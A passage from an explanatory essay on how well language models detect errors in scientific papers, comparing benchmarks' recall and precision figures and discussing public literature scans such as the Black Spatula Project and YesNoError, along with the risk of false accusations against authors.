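The scores also depend on which errors each test kept. Litvak threw out his first set as too easy, and FLAWS kept only errors that a model had already failed to find, while the AAAI test didn't filter for difficulty. FLAWS also limited comments to ten passages per paper, and Litvak set no comparable limit. The AAAI system ran on a model from 2025, so its lower score is weak evidence that its design is worse than OpenAIReview's.

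A fair comparison between two models would give both the same altered papers, prompt and limit on comments, and would use one rule for what counts as a catch. It would also report recall for each type of error, so that strong results on arithmetic couldn't hide weak results on citations. Comparisons within one study can come close to this, as when Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence prompt, but even then the result applies only to that prompt. On machine learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 33 points behind Claude Opus 4.7 with the one-sentence prompt and 17 points behind with a 471-word prompt.

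### From seeded errors to real ones

None of the four studies includes real errors, so they can't show whether a system that catches 70% of planted errors would catch 70% of real ones. It would probably catch fewer, because an edit usually changes one place in a paper and the rest still agrees with the original. If the abstract mentions 140 galaxies and the table lists 14, comparing the two reveals the error. But an author who makes a mistake early on often carries it through the whole paper. In the black-plastic study, nothing else in the paper contradicted the mistaken intake of 34,700 nanograms.

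Some benchmarks select for the first kind of error. Zubeldia and colleagues accepted an edit only if the text it replaced occurred exactly once. Nguyen and colleagues used software to search the rest of the paper for passages related to each edit, then had a model judge whether the edit contradicted them. They also warn that errors written by language models may be the kind that language models tend to notice, which would inflate recall.

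The little direct evidence doesn't show whether models find real errors harder or easier to catch than seeded ones. In Google's test on real errors from SPOT, Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own caught 55% of 29 flawed equations and proofs. On the seeded mathematical errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the same model caught between 2% and 80%, depending on the field and the prompt. The effect of the prompt is larger than any difference between the two kinds of error.

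The total catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. With the long prompt on astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of citation errors and between 73% and 80% of each of the other three types. Its total was 61% because the four types were about equally common. If half of all real errors were citation errors and the other types were equally common, the same rates would give a total of 47%. If one in ten were citation errors, the total would be 70%.

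Litvak suggests estimating the mix of errors in real papers from what the systems find. If a system catches 10% of planted errors of some type, one could assume that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as it reports. This requires that the system catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, which is the point in doubt, and that every error it reports be real. As Litvak notes, the method also fails for any type of error that no system catches, because there is no count to multiply.

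Planted errors also leave out much of what human reviewers object to. Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers of 70 conference papers raised about nine concerns per paper that none of three AI systems raised, such as doubts about novelty, scope or motivation. In a survey of reviewers and chairs at AAAI-26, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 47% agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch.

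Papers with published corrections would allow a more direct test of whether recall carries over from planted errors to real ones. The original version contains the real error. Researchers could plant an error of the same type in the corrected version and carry it through the text as far as the real one went. They would then give each version separately to the same model, with the same prompt, comment limit and judge. The test would probably be small, because the papers and their corrections would have to be newer than the model's training data.

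## Counting false alarms

Recall measures only how many of the listed errors a model finds, so a model can have high recall even if most of its objections are wrong. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, for example, measures only recall. Researchers who have measured precision report figures from about 6% to above 80%. They tested different models and used different rules for deciding that an objection was wrong, and the choice of rule alone can change the figure by tens of percentage points.

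### Counting every unmatched flag as false

The easiest rule to apply counts any flag that matches no listed error as false, so it needs no experts. Son and colleagues used this rule for SPOT, their benchmark of errors that authors had admitted. o3 (April 2025) had the highest precision, 6.1%.

o3's recall of 21.1% means it caught about 19 of the 91 errors. If those catches made up 6.1% of its flags, it raised about 315 flags on the 83 papers, or just under four per paper, and roughly 296 of them matched nothing on the list. Using its pass@1 score of 18.4% instead gives a total of about 275 flags.

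Under this rule, precision is simply

(recall × number of listed errors) / number of flags

The formula does not depend on whether the 296 unmatched flags are correct, so o3's precision would still be 6.1% even if all of them were. Even if o3 had caught every listed error, its precision with 315 flags would have been only 29%.

The 6.1% is therefore best read as a minimum, assuming the matches are right. Precision would be about 15% if one in ten of the unmatched flags pointed to a real error, and 53% if half of them did. Son and colleagues advise readers who doubt that the list is complete to rely on recall instead.

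### Were the unmatched flags really wrong?

Son and colleagues had specialists check the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on a few papers in mathematics and materials science. When a specialist couldn't settle a point, the researchers asked the paper's authors.

Many of the flags were plainly mistaken. One mathematics paper had been withdrawn because of a gap in the proofs of two central theorems. Both models objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap didn't affect. According to o3, the paper misquoted a standard result, the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, but the specialist found nothing wrong with the formula. Son and colleagues suggest that the paper's version may look different from the one models usually encounter online.

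In a paper on porous materials, o3 wrongly reported a contradiction between the optimal acid concentration, given as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre, and the 0.2 moles per litre used in the experiments. The lower figures refer to the final mixture, while 0.2 is the concentration of the acid before mixing. o3 also reported that the paper had no proper comparison with earlier materials, but the comparison was in the supplementary file, which o3 didn't have.

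Gemini 2.5 Pro found one real error in the same paper that wasn't on the list. The paper gave a surface area as 1,606 square centimetres per gram when the unit should have been square metres, which made the value 10,000 times too small. Son and colleagues say this was the only real unlisted error they saw, and they treat the list as complete on that basis.

Their appendix gives reasons to doubt this. It includes the six flags o3 raised on the climate paper whose author had used the wrong logarithm. One flag correctly identified the logarithm. The other five count as false alarms under the SPOT rule, but Son and colleagues don't discuss whether those five were right.

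At least two of the five seem sound, if o3 described the paper accurately. One is that the author confused how long a single molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air (a few years) with how long a raised concentration takes to fall (far longer). The other concerns a calculation of air temperature from pressure and density, which the author took as evidence against the greenhouse effect because the result matched measured temperatures. The gas law relates these three quantities whatever is warming the air, so the match shows nothing about the cause.

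The appendix also leaves some flags on a paper about plastic films unresolved. Both models reported that the paper gives two very different conductivities for the same untreated film. Gemini also quoted it as saying that an energy barrier "decreased" from 0.116 to 1.03 electronvolts, which would be an increase. Someone would have to check the paper, because Gemini misread other values in it. Agreement between the models isn't enough, since both also wrongly flagged the same adhesion figure. According to the specialist, o3 had confused the data for two test liquids.

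The case studies support the conclusion that most of o3's unmatched flags were probably wrong or trivial, but not Son and colleagues' stronger claim in the main text that real errors outside the list are "highly unlikely". In their limitations section, Son and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be missing some true errors and recommend that experts check the models' flags a second time.

### Having people check every flag

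Bianchi and colleagues did check them, for a system that reported in December 2025 on published machine-learning papers. Their checker makes two passes over each paper, both with GPT-5:

1. The first model looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proofs and contradictions between the text and a table. Its instructions tell it to ignore novelty, writing quality and choices of experimental design.
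2. The second model rechecks each reported mistake, discards those it considers false, and marks any that might be substantive.

A smaller model then sorts the remaining flags by type, and another GPT-5 call suggests corrections. The whole process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

People then judged 316 surviving flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. A flag counted as correct if it identified any objective mistake, however small. With 316 flags, chance alone could move the precision by about four percentage points either way.

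Bianchi and colleagues judged the flags themselves. They had built the checker, so they had a reason to agree with it, and they could see its objections, which gave them an argument for agreeing. They don't report how often two annotators agreed that a flag was correct, but they mention that annotators disagreed about which mistakes were substantive.

Their published examples show that they did some of the checking carefully. In one case, the checker objected to a step in a proof that a certain kind of neural network always gives different graphs different representations. The reviewer went further and constructed two different graphs with the same representation, which showed that the theorem itself was false. In another paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Confirmed mistakes could also be minor, as when a paper gave the number of optimisation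 steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

The choice of papers could also affect the measured precision. Bianchi and colleagues drew the 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. Only 24% to 36% of papers met that condition, depending on the venue. The sample averaged 5.3 flags per paper, compared with 4.7 across all 2,500 papers. It may contain unusually flawed papers, which would raise precision, or papers that the checker had misunderstood, which would lower it. Finding out which would require checking flags on the other papers too.

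The 53 false alarms typically came from unusual notation or faulty PDF conversion. One paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker reported that Z was something else, perhaps because other authors use that letter differently. In another paper, the conversion software dropped a square root, changing a correct rate of 1/√n to 1/n, which the checker reported as an error.

The same thing happened in early runs on SPOT. In one mathematics paper, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported different conversion errors as the authors' mistakes. After Son and colleagues improved the conversion, o3 reported no errors in that paper, even though its authors had acknowledged a hidden assumption in one of the theorems.

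Checking every flag doesn't reveal which errors the checker missed. To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues inserted errors into five of their own earlier papers. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six errors per copy, and ran the checker three times on every copy. On average, it found 60.0% of the 90 seeded errors, with rates from 53.8% for wrong cross-references to 66.7% for mathematics. The 83.2% figure comes from different papers, with real errors rather than seeded ones.

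### Judging flags on clean copies

A benchmark that compares a dozen systems produces far more flags than a few authors can read, so *Auditing AI peer reviewers* leaves most of the checking to models. In 2026, Zubeldia, Bolliet and their co-authors ran their reviewing systems on clean copies of the 30 preprints in which they had planted errors. Flags on these copies can still be right, because the preprints may contain their authors' own errors.

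GPT-4.1 first picks out the definite objections in each review, leaving out tentative ones and matters of interpretation. The next step depends on the kind of objection:

- For citations, two judge models read the cited paper, and a third breaks ties.
- For numbers, GPT-4.1 turns the objection into a calculation, and a Python program carries it out.
- For mathematics, a module from Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewing system, tests the objection with algebra software.
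- For everything else, three judge models read the paper and vote.

Each flag is classified as confirmed, false or ambiguous. Zubeldia and colleagues define a system's false-positive rate as the share of all its flags on clean copies that are clearly false. On astrophysics papers, the rate was below 9% for every system except two small open-weight ones. On machine-learning papers, it was below 10% for six of the nine other systems. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% (about three of 106 flags) and 4.0% (about four of 99).

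Subtracting these rates from 100% doesn't give precision, because ambiguous flags count toward the total but not as false positives. Suppose a system raises 100 flags, of which 72 are confirmed, 20 are ambiguous and 8 are clearly false. Its false-positive rate is 8%, but its precision is 72% if all the ambiguous flags are wrong and 92% if they are all right. If three models read the whole paper and still can't settle an objection, a busy author might well consider it a waste of time, but it doesn't raise the false-positive rate.

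Mathematical objections were much less reliable than the rest. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were clearly false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of the false positives in both fields.

Part of that difference may come from the judges. Algebra software can refute an equation, while a panel of models can find some merit in almost any general complaint. Judges on the general panel often disagreed with one another, and nobody compared their verdicts with a person's. The mathematics module had missed most of the mathematical errors that Skepthical's reviews caught in astrophysics. If it also misjudges objections, some of the 30% and 67% would be its mistakes. The machine-learning papers also contain fewer equations, so the 67% may be based on few flags.

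### When fewer false alarms raise the rate

A false-positive rate can also rise while the number of false alarms falls. This happened with GPT-5.5 on the 15 clean machine-learning papers when the researchers replaced the one-sentence prompt with the 5,946-word one.

| GPT-5.5 on machine-learning papers (2026) | One sentence | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on clean copies | 131 | 69 |
| Clearly false flags | 12 | 9 |
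| Share of flags clearly false | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Clearly false flags per paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The long prompt roughly halved the number of general objections, which are rarely wrong, so most of the flags that disappeared were not false alarms. It also raised recall on planted errors from 63.9% to 81.1%. Judging the two prompts by false-positive rate alone would therefore favour the one that misses more planted errors.

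### How 6% and 83% can both be right

The figures from Son and colleagues and from Bianchi and colleagues do not conflict, because they measure different things. Son and colleagues found that 6.1% of o3's flags matched an error the paper's authors had admitted. Bianchi and colleagues found that 83.2% of the GPT-5 checker's flags identified a mistake of any size. o3 raised about four flags per paper, and the checker raised about five.

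One difference is how serious an error has to be to count. Every error on SPOT's list led to a correction or a retraction, and SPOT told models in its prompt to report only flaws that directly undermine the paper's scientific validity. Bianchi and colleagues counted a reference to the wrong figure as a mistake, and their checker was supposed to report it.

People judged 86 of the 316 flags, or 27%, to be both real and substantive. This differs from the 83.2% only because the definition of a correct flag has changed; the papers, model and flags are the same. The share would probably be lower among all published papers, because the sample included only papers with at least one potentially substantive flag.

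Someone who cares only about substantive mistakes could read just the flags the checker marked as substantive. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 that way, and people agreed on 62 of them (82%). But Bianchi and colleagues don't say how many of the 53 false alarms were also marked substantive, so the share of marked flags that were real and substantive could be anywhere from 48% (if all of them were) to 82% (if none were). Someone who read only the marked flags would also miss 24 of the 86 substantive mistakes.

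Unlisted errors account for another part of the gap. Suppose each of the 60 papers in the GPT-5 study had one listed error, as most SPOT papers do, and the checker caught 60% of them, in line with its recall on seeded errors. Then only 36 of its 316 flags would match a listed error, and its precision under SPOT's rule would be 11%, even though people confirmed 263 of the flags.

| Flags | What counts as correct | Precision |
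|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) on 83 SPOT papers | Matches an error the authors admitted | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 checker (December 2025) on 60 machine-learning papers | Matches one listed error per paper (hypothetical) | 11% |
| The same flags | Real and substantive | 27% |
| The same flags | Any real objective mistake | 83.2% |

The models and papers differ too. GPT-5 is newer than o3, and a second pass had already removed some of its weaker flags. GPT-5 read papers from a single field, and its task included many small inconsistencies that a reader can check from the text. SPOT covers ten fields and includes duplicated figures, none of which o3 caught. These differences probably explain some of the remaining gap, but neither team scored its flags under the other's rule, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes.

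The two figures do not show that error detection improved from 6% to 83% in seven months. They also do not mean that five out of six flags from the GPT-5 checker will reveal something important about a paper.

### Catching more errors and raising more false alarms

A checker can usually catch more errors by objecting more readily. If a model that raises only near-certain objections starts raising less certain ones too, some of the new objections will be right, so recall will rise. But a smaller share of them will be right than of the near-certain ones, so precision tends to fall.

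*Auditing AI peer reviewers* shows this with prompts run on one set of papers. The table gives the share of flags on clean copies that were clearly false.

| System (2026) | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, 471 words | Astrophysics, 5,946 words | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, 471 words | Machine learning, 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 13.0% |
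| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | 7.4% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

On astrophysics papers, replacing a one-sentence prompt with a 471-word one raised GPT-5.5's recall from 60.5% to 68.9% and doubled the share of its flags that were clearly false. The longer prompt includes instructions to check the mathematics, and most of the extra false flags were about mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught far more mathematical errors with the longer prompt, but more than a quarter of its flags on clean copies were clearly false.

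The trade-off can change with the prompt. With the 5,946-word prompt, GPT-5.5 caught about as many of the astrophysics errors as with a one-sentence prompt, but its clearly false share fell from 8.7% to 3.4%. Gemini's recall tripled and its false share fell slightly. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test which of the detailed instructions caused the improvement. On machine-learning papers, the long prompt raised recall for all three models but also raised their false shares, so the astrophysics results may not carry over to other fields.

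Giving a model less to read can also raise precision without lowering recall, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model reads more accurately. When Son and colleagues showed models only the page that contained a known error, o3's precision rose by 3.7 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.7, and recall rose as well. One page gives a model far fewer things to object to than a whole paper does, and every unmatched flag counts as false on SPOT, so precision would tend to rise even with no improvement in reading. A user also doesn't know in advance which page has the error.

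### What a second pass costs

The usual way to get rid of false alarms is to have a model reject them, as the second pass of the GPT-5 checker does. Some correct flags are bound to go as well. If a filter keeps a share *a* of the correct flags and a share *b* of the false ones, it changes the first pass's precision *p* and recall *r* as follows:

new precision = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

new recall = *ar*

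A good filter has a high *a* and a low *b*. Bianchi and colleagues report neither, because they give precision and recall only for the flags that survived. Very different filters could have produced roughly the same published results. In both of these invented cases, half of the flags from the first pass are correct:

| | Mild filter | Harsh filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before filtering | 67% | 80% |
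| Correct flags kept | 90% | 75% |
| False flags kept | 20% | 17% |
| Recall after filtering | 60% | 60% |
| Precision after filtering | 82% | 82% |

The mild filter lowers recall by 7 percentage points and the harsh one lowers it by 20. A user who can tolerate more false alarms might prefer to skip the harsh filter, but the published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

A filter also works poorly when it makes the same mistakes as the first model. Both passes of the checker use GPT-5, so both can misread unusual notation in the same way. If the second pass reads the same converted text, it will find the same square root missing. Using a different model, or the original page images, might catch more of these cases, though Bianchi and colleagues didn't test either.

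Skepthical's module for numerical errors has a stricter filter. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 separately list numerical statements to check, and the module keeps a statement only if both have quoted the same passage, copied the same number and chosen the same kind of check. GPT-4.1 then reads the passage without seeing the number they copied and must report the same one before a program does the arithmetic. The module is therefore unlikely to flag a number that a model misread or invented.

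But the numerical module can't catch an error in a statement it never checks. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical's reviews caught 36 planted numerical errors, and the module's own report contained 27 of them. It missed the other nine because it never selected those statements for checking. The models that read the whole paper more loosely found them, so Skepthical could keep the strict filter without losing those catches. The researchers haven't published how many of the nine the agreement rule removed.

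The missing measurement would be easy to make for the GPT-5 checker. Its builders already have 15 altered papers with 90 seeded errors, and the checker's first pass produces a list of flags before the second pass discards any. Scoring that first list against the 90 errors would show how much the second pass reduces recall. Measuring how much it improves precision would take longer, because people would also have to judge the discarded flags.

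## Running error checks on the published literature

People who run a model on published papers and post the results publicly accuse a named author of a mistake whenever the model raises a false alarm, whereas in a benchmark a false alarm only lowers the model's score. Published papers also have no list of known errors, so people who know the field have to judge the model's flags. Two projects from the winter of 2024–25 soon had more flags than they could find people to check.

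### From a viral post to 500 papers

After the multiplication error in the black-plastic study became news, the AI experts Ethan Mollick and Nick Gibb pointed out that chatbots could sometimes find it with a prompt as simple as "carefully check the math in this paper". According to FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers*, Steve Newman, an entrepreneur in San Francisco, then posted that someone should try this at scale, and the suggestion went viral.

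Newman proposed running a few prompts on 1,000 papers to see what turned up. In the December 2024 newsletter *AI #95*, Zvi called the proposal reasonable but noted that Claude had needed extra prompting to find the black-plastic error. This is a limitation because a reader who doesn't know about an error has no reason to keep prompting.

Five days after the post, the Black Spatula Project had more than 250 people in its WhatsApp community and 242 on Discord. Members compared prompts and models, and began a database of papers with known flaws. They had also found an apparent error in how a peer-reviewed paper on dengue fever grouped mild and severe cases, and had told its author. Many other possible errors they had flagged were still unverified.

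By March 2025 the volunteers had analysed about 500 papers with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, according to heise online's summary of a Nature report. Checking each paper cost between 15 cents and several dollars, depending on its length and the sequence of prompts.

These 500 papers are not the random sample Newman first proposed. The volunteers were still looking for the best method, so they collected papers already known to contain errors and tested prompts on them. If many of the 500 came from that collection, the project's reported false-alarm rate of around ten percent may not apply to ordinary papers. It is also unclear what the rate is a percentage of.

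To get flags checked, the project asked experts to enter their names and fields in a shared spreadsheet, but this didn't bring in enough of them. Newman told Nature that finding experts was the project's biggest bottleneck.

It is unclear how active The Black Spatula Project still is. In May 2026 its website listed no findings and did not show how many of the project's flags were right. The site still invited volunteers to try o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.5, all models from 2024, and to record the results in a spreadsheet. The project's chat groups may be busier than the website.

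Zhang and Abernethy, who tested models on withdrawn arXiv papers, say the project inspired their proposal to use language models as quality checkers rather than as reviewers. Referees would then have more time for questions such as whether a paper is new or important.

### A company that scanned 40,000 papers

Matt Schlicht's company YesNoError analysed more than 37,000 papers in its first two months, heise online reported in March 2025. It runs several o1 agents on each paper, with each agent meant to find a particular kind of error, and then uses o1 to combine their results. The company says it trained the agents on synthetic data.

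YesNoError's *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, an undated version of the company's website, reports that its checker had processed 40,318 papers at an average cost of $0.30 each, or about $12,000 in total. The site also advertises the company's own cryptocurrency. The checker reported 3,544 potential issues in 1,333 papers, or 3.3% of the total. The table shows how many papers had each kind of issue, and many had more than one kind.

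| Kind of issue | Papers | Share of the 1,333 flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,256 | 94% |
| Discrepancies | 532 | 40% |
| Methodology | 389 | 29% |
| Interpretation | 241 | 18% |
| Mathematics | 180 | 14% |
| Figures | 17 | 1% |

The company flags problems with writing far more often than any other kind, although it describes its work as a search for mathematical errors and data discrepancies. It flagged mathematical errors in only 180 papers, about one in 220 of those it processed.

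The site's first page of results, which covers five papers, gives a sense of what the checker considers an issue. Four of the papers involve GLP-1, a hormone that helps to control blood sugar, or drugs that imitate it. Four of the five papers have writing flags and three have methodology flags, but none has a flag for mathematics, figures or discrepancies. In one paper, the checker flagged the spellings "Exendien-4" and "exein-din-4" for the drug exendin-4. In another, it mentioned limitations that, in its words, "do not invalidate the study's overall approach".

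Some of these flags probably point to errors introduced by PDF conversion, not by the authors. The checker flagged leftover LaTeX code around a trademark symbol in one paper. Such code is unlikely to be visible in a published article, so the conversion software most likely produced it. The checker also flagged a paper in which the drug name NLY01 appeared as "NLYO1". This may be another conversion error, since the software can easily misread a zero as a letter.

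The more useful flags need an expert to assess them. For a study of an engineered probiotic in mice, the checker reported that no control group had received the unmodified bacterium. Without that group, the benefit might come from the bacterium itself rather than from the hormone it was engineered to produce. This criticism is substantive if correct, but someone would have to read the paper to see whether another control served the same purpose.

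In March 2025, most of the papers on YesNoError's list of errors still needed a human check. The company planned to recruit checkers through ResearchHub, a platform that pays researchers in its own cryptocurrency for reviews and other work. Payment could attract experts who would not volunteer, though a fixed payment per verdict also rewards people for deciding quickly. The website doesn't show how many issues people have confirmed or rejected, so readers can't use it to calculate YesNoError's precision.

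### Private drafts and public accusations

The first argument for checking papers this way is its low cost. Newman estimated that checking every new scientific paper would cost roughly $1 million a year, and checking those from the previous twenty years about $10 million, based on an early estimate of 25 cents per paper. At YesNoError's average of $0.30 per paper, checking all 90 million papers that it says exist would cost $27 million. These sums cover the model's work but not the experts'.

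Supporters also think human reviewers should not miss simple errors that a model could catch. Zvi argues that a review process is not doing its job if it never uses a model to look for problems. Bianchi and colleagues, who scanned 2,500 machine-learning papers, say that errors in published work can spread into later studies, distort comparisons between methods and affect products built on the results.

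These arguments support checking papers but leave open when to check them and who should see the flags. Many Black Spatula volunteers favoured checking papers before publication, when a correction is easiest and nobody's reputation suffers.

Newman used hypothetical numbers to show why the same checker might suit an author but not a public scan of the literature. Suppose 5% of papers contain an important error that a reader could spot, and a checker catches half of these but also flags 10% of the other papers. Out of 1,000 papers, it would flag 25 flawed ones and 95 sound ones. An author might be willing to read about five reports to find one real error, but someone scanning the literature would have to identify the 95 false accusations before publishing anything.

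A checker that flags fewer papers could change this. In Newman's second example, the checker catches only 30% of the flawed papers but flags just 0.1% of the sound ones, so about 15 of every 16 flagged papers have an error. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged a far larger share of papers, at least 24% at every venue even when counting only potentially substantive mistakes.

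However, authors may not bother to run a checker. Marius Terblanche, one of the volunteers, asked what would persuade a health researcher to add another step to an already tedious submission process. Sam Schillace, a co-founder of Google Docs, suggested that the project announce that it would start publishing a report card on every new paper in six months, and let authors use the tool themselves in the meantime.

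Schillace's plan would give honest authors a reason to check their work, but it would also let dishonest authors revise a paper until it passed. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because a paper that passes a reliable arithmetic check has correct arithmetic. It matters much more when checking for signs of fabricated data, because an author could remove those signs and still use the fabricated data.

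There is some evidence that authors find private checks useful. In a pilot of Google's Paper Assistant Tool at the machine-learning conference ICML, 35.4% of authors with theoretical work said the tool had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many bad suggestions the authors had to read.

The objections to public scans are mostly about harm to the people whose papers are flagged. Newman himself warned that critics could use a minor error to discredit a politically inconvenient result, or mistake an innocent error for fraud. He compared the risk to that of AI-essay detectors, which have led to false accusations against students. GJ Hagenaars, another volunteer, wanted every tool to carry a prominent disclaimer that nothing replaces checking the reported errors.

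Psychologists had a similar dispute in 2016 over statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other statistics printed in a paper. According to FQxI, statcheck scanned 30,000 papers. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives*, objected to the automatic posting of statcheck's reports on PubPeer, a site for public criticism of papers. In one report, the program found 86 statistical results and marked 18 as potentially wrong.

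statcheck does only arithmetic, but it can still raise false alarms when a paper follows a convention that the program doesn't expect. One of Schmidt's examples concerns a standard correction in the analysis of variance. The correction reduces the degrees of freedom, two numbers that help determine the p-value, but authors at the time commonly printed the uncorrected ones.

Suppose a paper reports F(2, 38) = 3.50 and a corrected p-value of 0.07. Recalculating the p-value from the printed numbers gives 0.04, which is on the other side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The reported p-value would appear wrong, although the authors had done the analysis properly.

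Authors also might not learn about a report on them. Schmidt noticed that notification seemed to fail when an author had changed affiliation, and advised everybody to check PubPeer regularly. An author who doesn't know about a false alarm can't answer it, and a reader who finds the report may take the silence as agreement.

Even correct flags could do some harm. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025), an essay on public trust, warns that people may treat the results of mass audits as proof that science is broken. How a scan counts errors affects this risk. Someone could describe YesNoError's total as "1,333 papers with errors", and readers would not guess that 94% of those papers had a complaint about the writing.

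Checking flags before publishing them would meet most of these objections, but a scan could then go no faster than experts could check its flags. If each of YesNoError's 3,544 issues took half an hour to check, one person would need about 1,770 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The GPT-5 checker raised an average of 4.7 flags per machine-learning paper. At that rate, 40,318 papers would produce about 190,000 flags, and checking them at half an hour each would take more than 50 years of full-time work.

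### Scans whose flags people checked

Some smaller or narrower scans have avoided this problem. In December 2024, Abhishaike Mahajan used o1 to look for errors in 59 papers from a workshop on machine learning in structural biology. It reported major errors in three papers, but Mahajan checked them and concluded that none was real.

He could reject two of the three flags himself, but he needed help from the paper's authors to reject the third. Its criticism was correct in theory but largely irrelevant to the problem the paper was studying. An outside expert who knew less about that problem might have confirmed the flag, so asking the authors can be worthwhile even though they have an interest in the answer.

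GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, looked for invented citations, a kind of error that is much easier to check. It scanned papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its software flags a reference if it can't find the cited work or if the reference only partly matches a real paper, for example by listing authors who don't exist. A member of the company's machine-learning team then checked every flagged citation by hand, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

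Checking whether a cited paper exists usually takes a search rather than specialist knowledge, so GPTZero didn't face the Black Spatula Project's shortage of experts. Manual checking can protect authors from false accusations, but a list of confirmed flags doesn't reveal the software's precision. If the staff confirmed 100 flags and rejected 10, precision would be 91%. If they confirmed the same 100 and rejected 300, it would be 25%, but the published list would be the same.

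A third approach is to make each flag quicker to judge. In 2026, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* presented AI-assembled audits of 50 papers, 25 each from *Mathematics of Operations Research* and *Mathematical Programming Computation*. Each audit links the paper's claims to its code, to calculations, to reruns of the experiments and to possible errors, so an expert can follow the evidence instead of starting from the paper and a one-line complaint.

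The possible errors remain unconfirmed. The audits' creators say their work doesn't yet establish precision, recall, how common errors are, or how good the two journals are. Next, they plan to have authors and experts judge the findings.

| Scan | Papers | Share of flags that people judged | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan, December 2024 | 59 | All three reports of major errors | Mahajan, with help from authors on one |
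| The Black Spatula Project, to March 2025 | About 500 | Not published | Volunteers |
| YesNoError, 2025 | 40,318 | Not published | Paid reviewers, under its plan |
| Bianchi and colleagues, December 2025 | 2,500 | About 3% | The researchers who built the checker |
| GPTZero, January 2026 | NeurIPS papers | All | GPTZero's staff |
| *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, 2026 | 50 | None yet | Authors and experts, under its plan |

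The 3% for Bianchi and colleagues is an estimate. At 4.7 flags per paper, their scan produced about 11,750 flags, and people judged 316 of them. Of the six scans, only theirs has a precision figure based on more than a handful of flags. In every scan where people completed a check, the people who ran it did most or all of the judging. Independent experts could disagree with them, particularly about flags like the third one in Mahajan's scan.

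Checking a random sample of flags is enough to estimate a scan's precision. A sample of 100 would estimate it to within about 10 percentage points and, at half an hour per flag, take 50 hours to check. YesNoError could have done this at any point. To estimate precision for mathematical flags, it would need a separate sample of them, because a random 100 would consist largely of complaints about writing and might include only a few about mathematics.

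If a checked sample of flags showed a precision of 83%, though, about 170 of every 1,000 unchecked flags would still be wrong, and nobody would know which authors had been wrongly flagged. A sample could be enough for a company that wants to advertise its checker, but a company that wants to post flags about named researchers should check every flag first.

### Why a scan can't measure recall

If experts had judged all 3,544 issues that YesNoError reported, we would know its exact precision but not its recall. No one knows how many of the 38,985 papers it didn't flag contain errors, or whether it missed other errors in the 1,333 papers it did flag. A benchmark avoids this problem because its builders start from a list of errors, even if the list is incomplete.

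The GPT-5 checker flagged 99.2% of machine-learning papers, while YesNoError's checker flagged 3.3% of papers, mostly in other fields. YesNoError's checker may have missed many errors, the company may have listed only some of what it found, or the two sets of papers may differ. The scans alone can't show which explanation is right, since a scan reveals little about what it missed.

Comparing a model's flags with those of human experts on the same papers is a partial check on the model. The Unjournal's *Proposal for comparing LLM-generated reviews to Unjournal evaluations*, a set of working notes that runs to June 2025, describes a plan to do this, possibly with the Black Spatula Project. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research, much of it in economics, so it already has detailed human criticism to compare with a model's.

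Suppose the human evaluators find 10 real errors in a set of papers and the model finds 20, with 5 errors on both lists. The model has found half of the errors the humans found. If the two searches were independent, half would also be a fair estimate of the model's recall on all the errors, so the total would be about 40.

But the searches probably aren't independent, because obvious errors are easy for both humans and models to find. The two lists would then overlap too much, making the model's recall look better than it is and the estimated total of 40 too low. The estimate would also leave out errors that neither could detect, such as a misread formula in a cited study that nobody opened.

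The planners also disagreed about how far to trust the human evaluations. Lorenzo Pacchiardi objected that these may be flawed, so a model that imitated them perfectly would not necessarily be the best reviewer. He suggested having other experts score human and AI reviews without knowing which was which. David Reinstein partly agreed, but thought a model that came close to the human evaluations might already be good enough for extensive use.

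The operators of a scan could also measure its recall years later if they keep a dated record of every flag. They would wait for some of the scanned papers to be corrected or retracted, then count how many of the admitted errors the model had already flagged. YesNoError already dates its entries, but half of all retractions have historically taken two years or more.

Such a test would still cover only errors that somebody eventually admits. It would work best if the operators had kept the flags private. Once a flag is public, an author may correct the paper because of it, and the model would then get credit for predicting a correction it caused.

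## Deciding how far to trust a machine's objection

Someone who receives a flag on a paper may have to decide whether to check it, whether to believe it, and whether to act on it in public, for example by writing to the journal. These decisions need very different levels of confidence. A flag can be worth checking even if it is probably wrong, but being probably right may not be enough to justify making it public.

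### When a flag is worth checking

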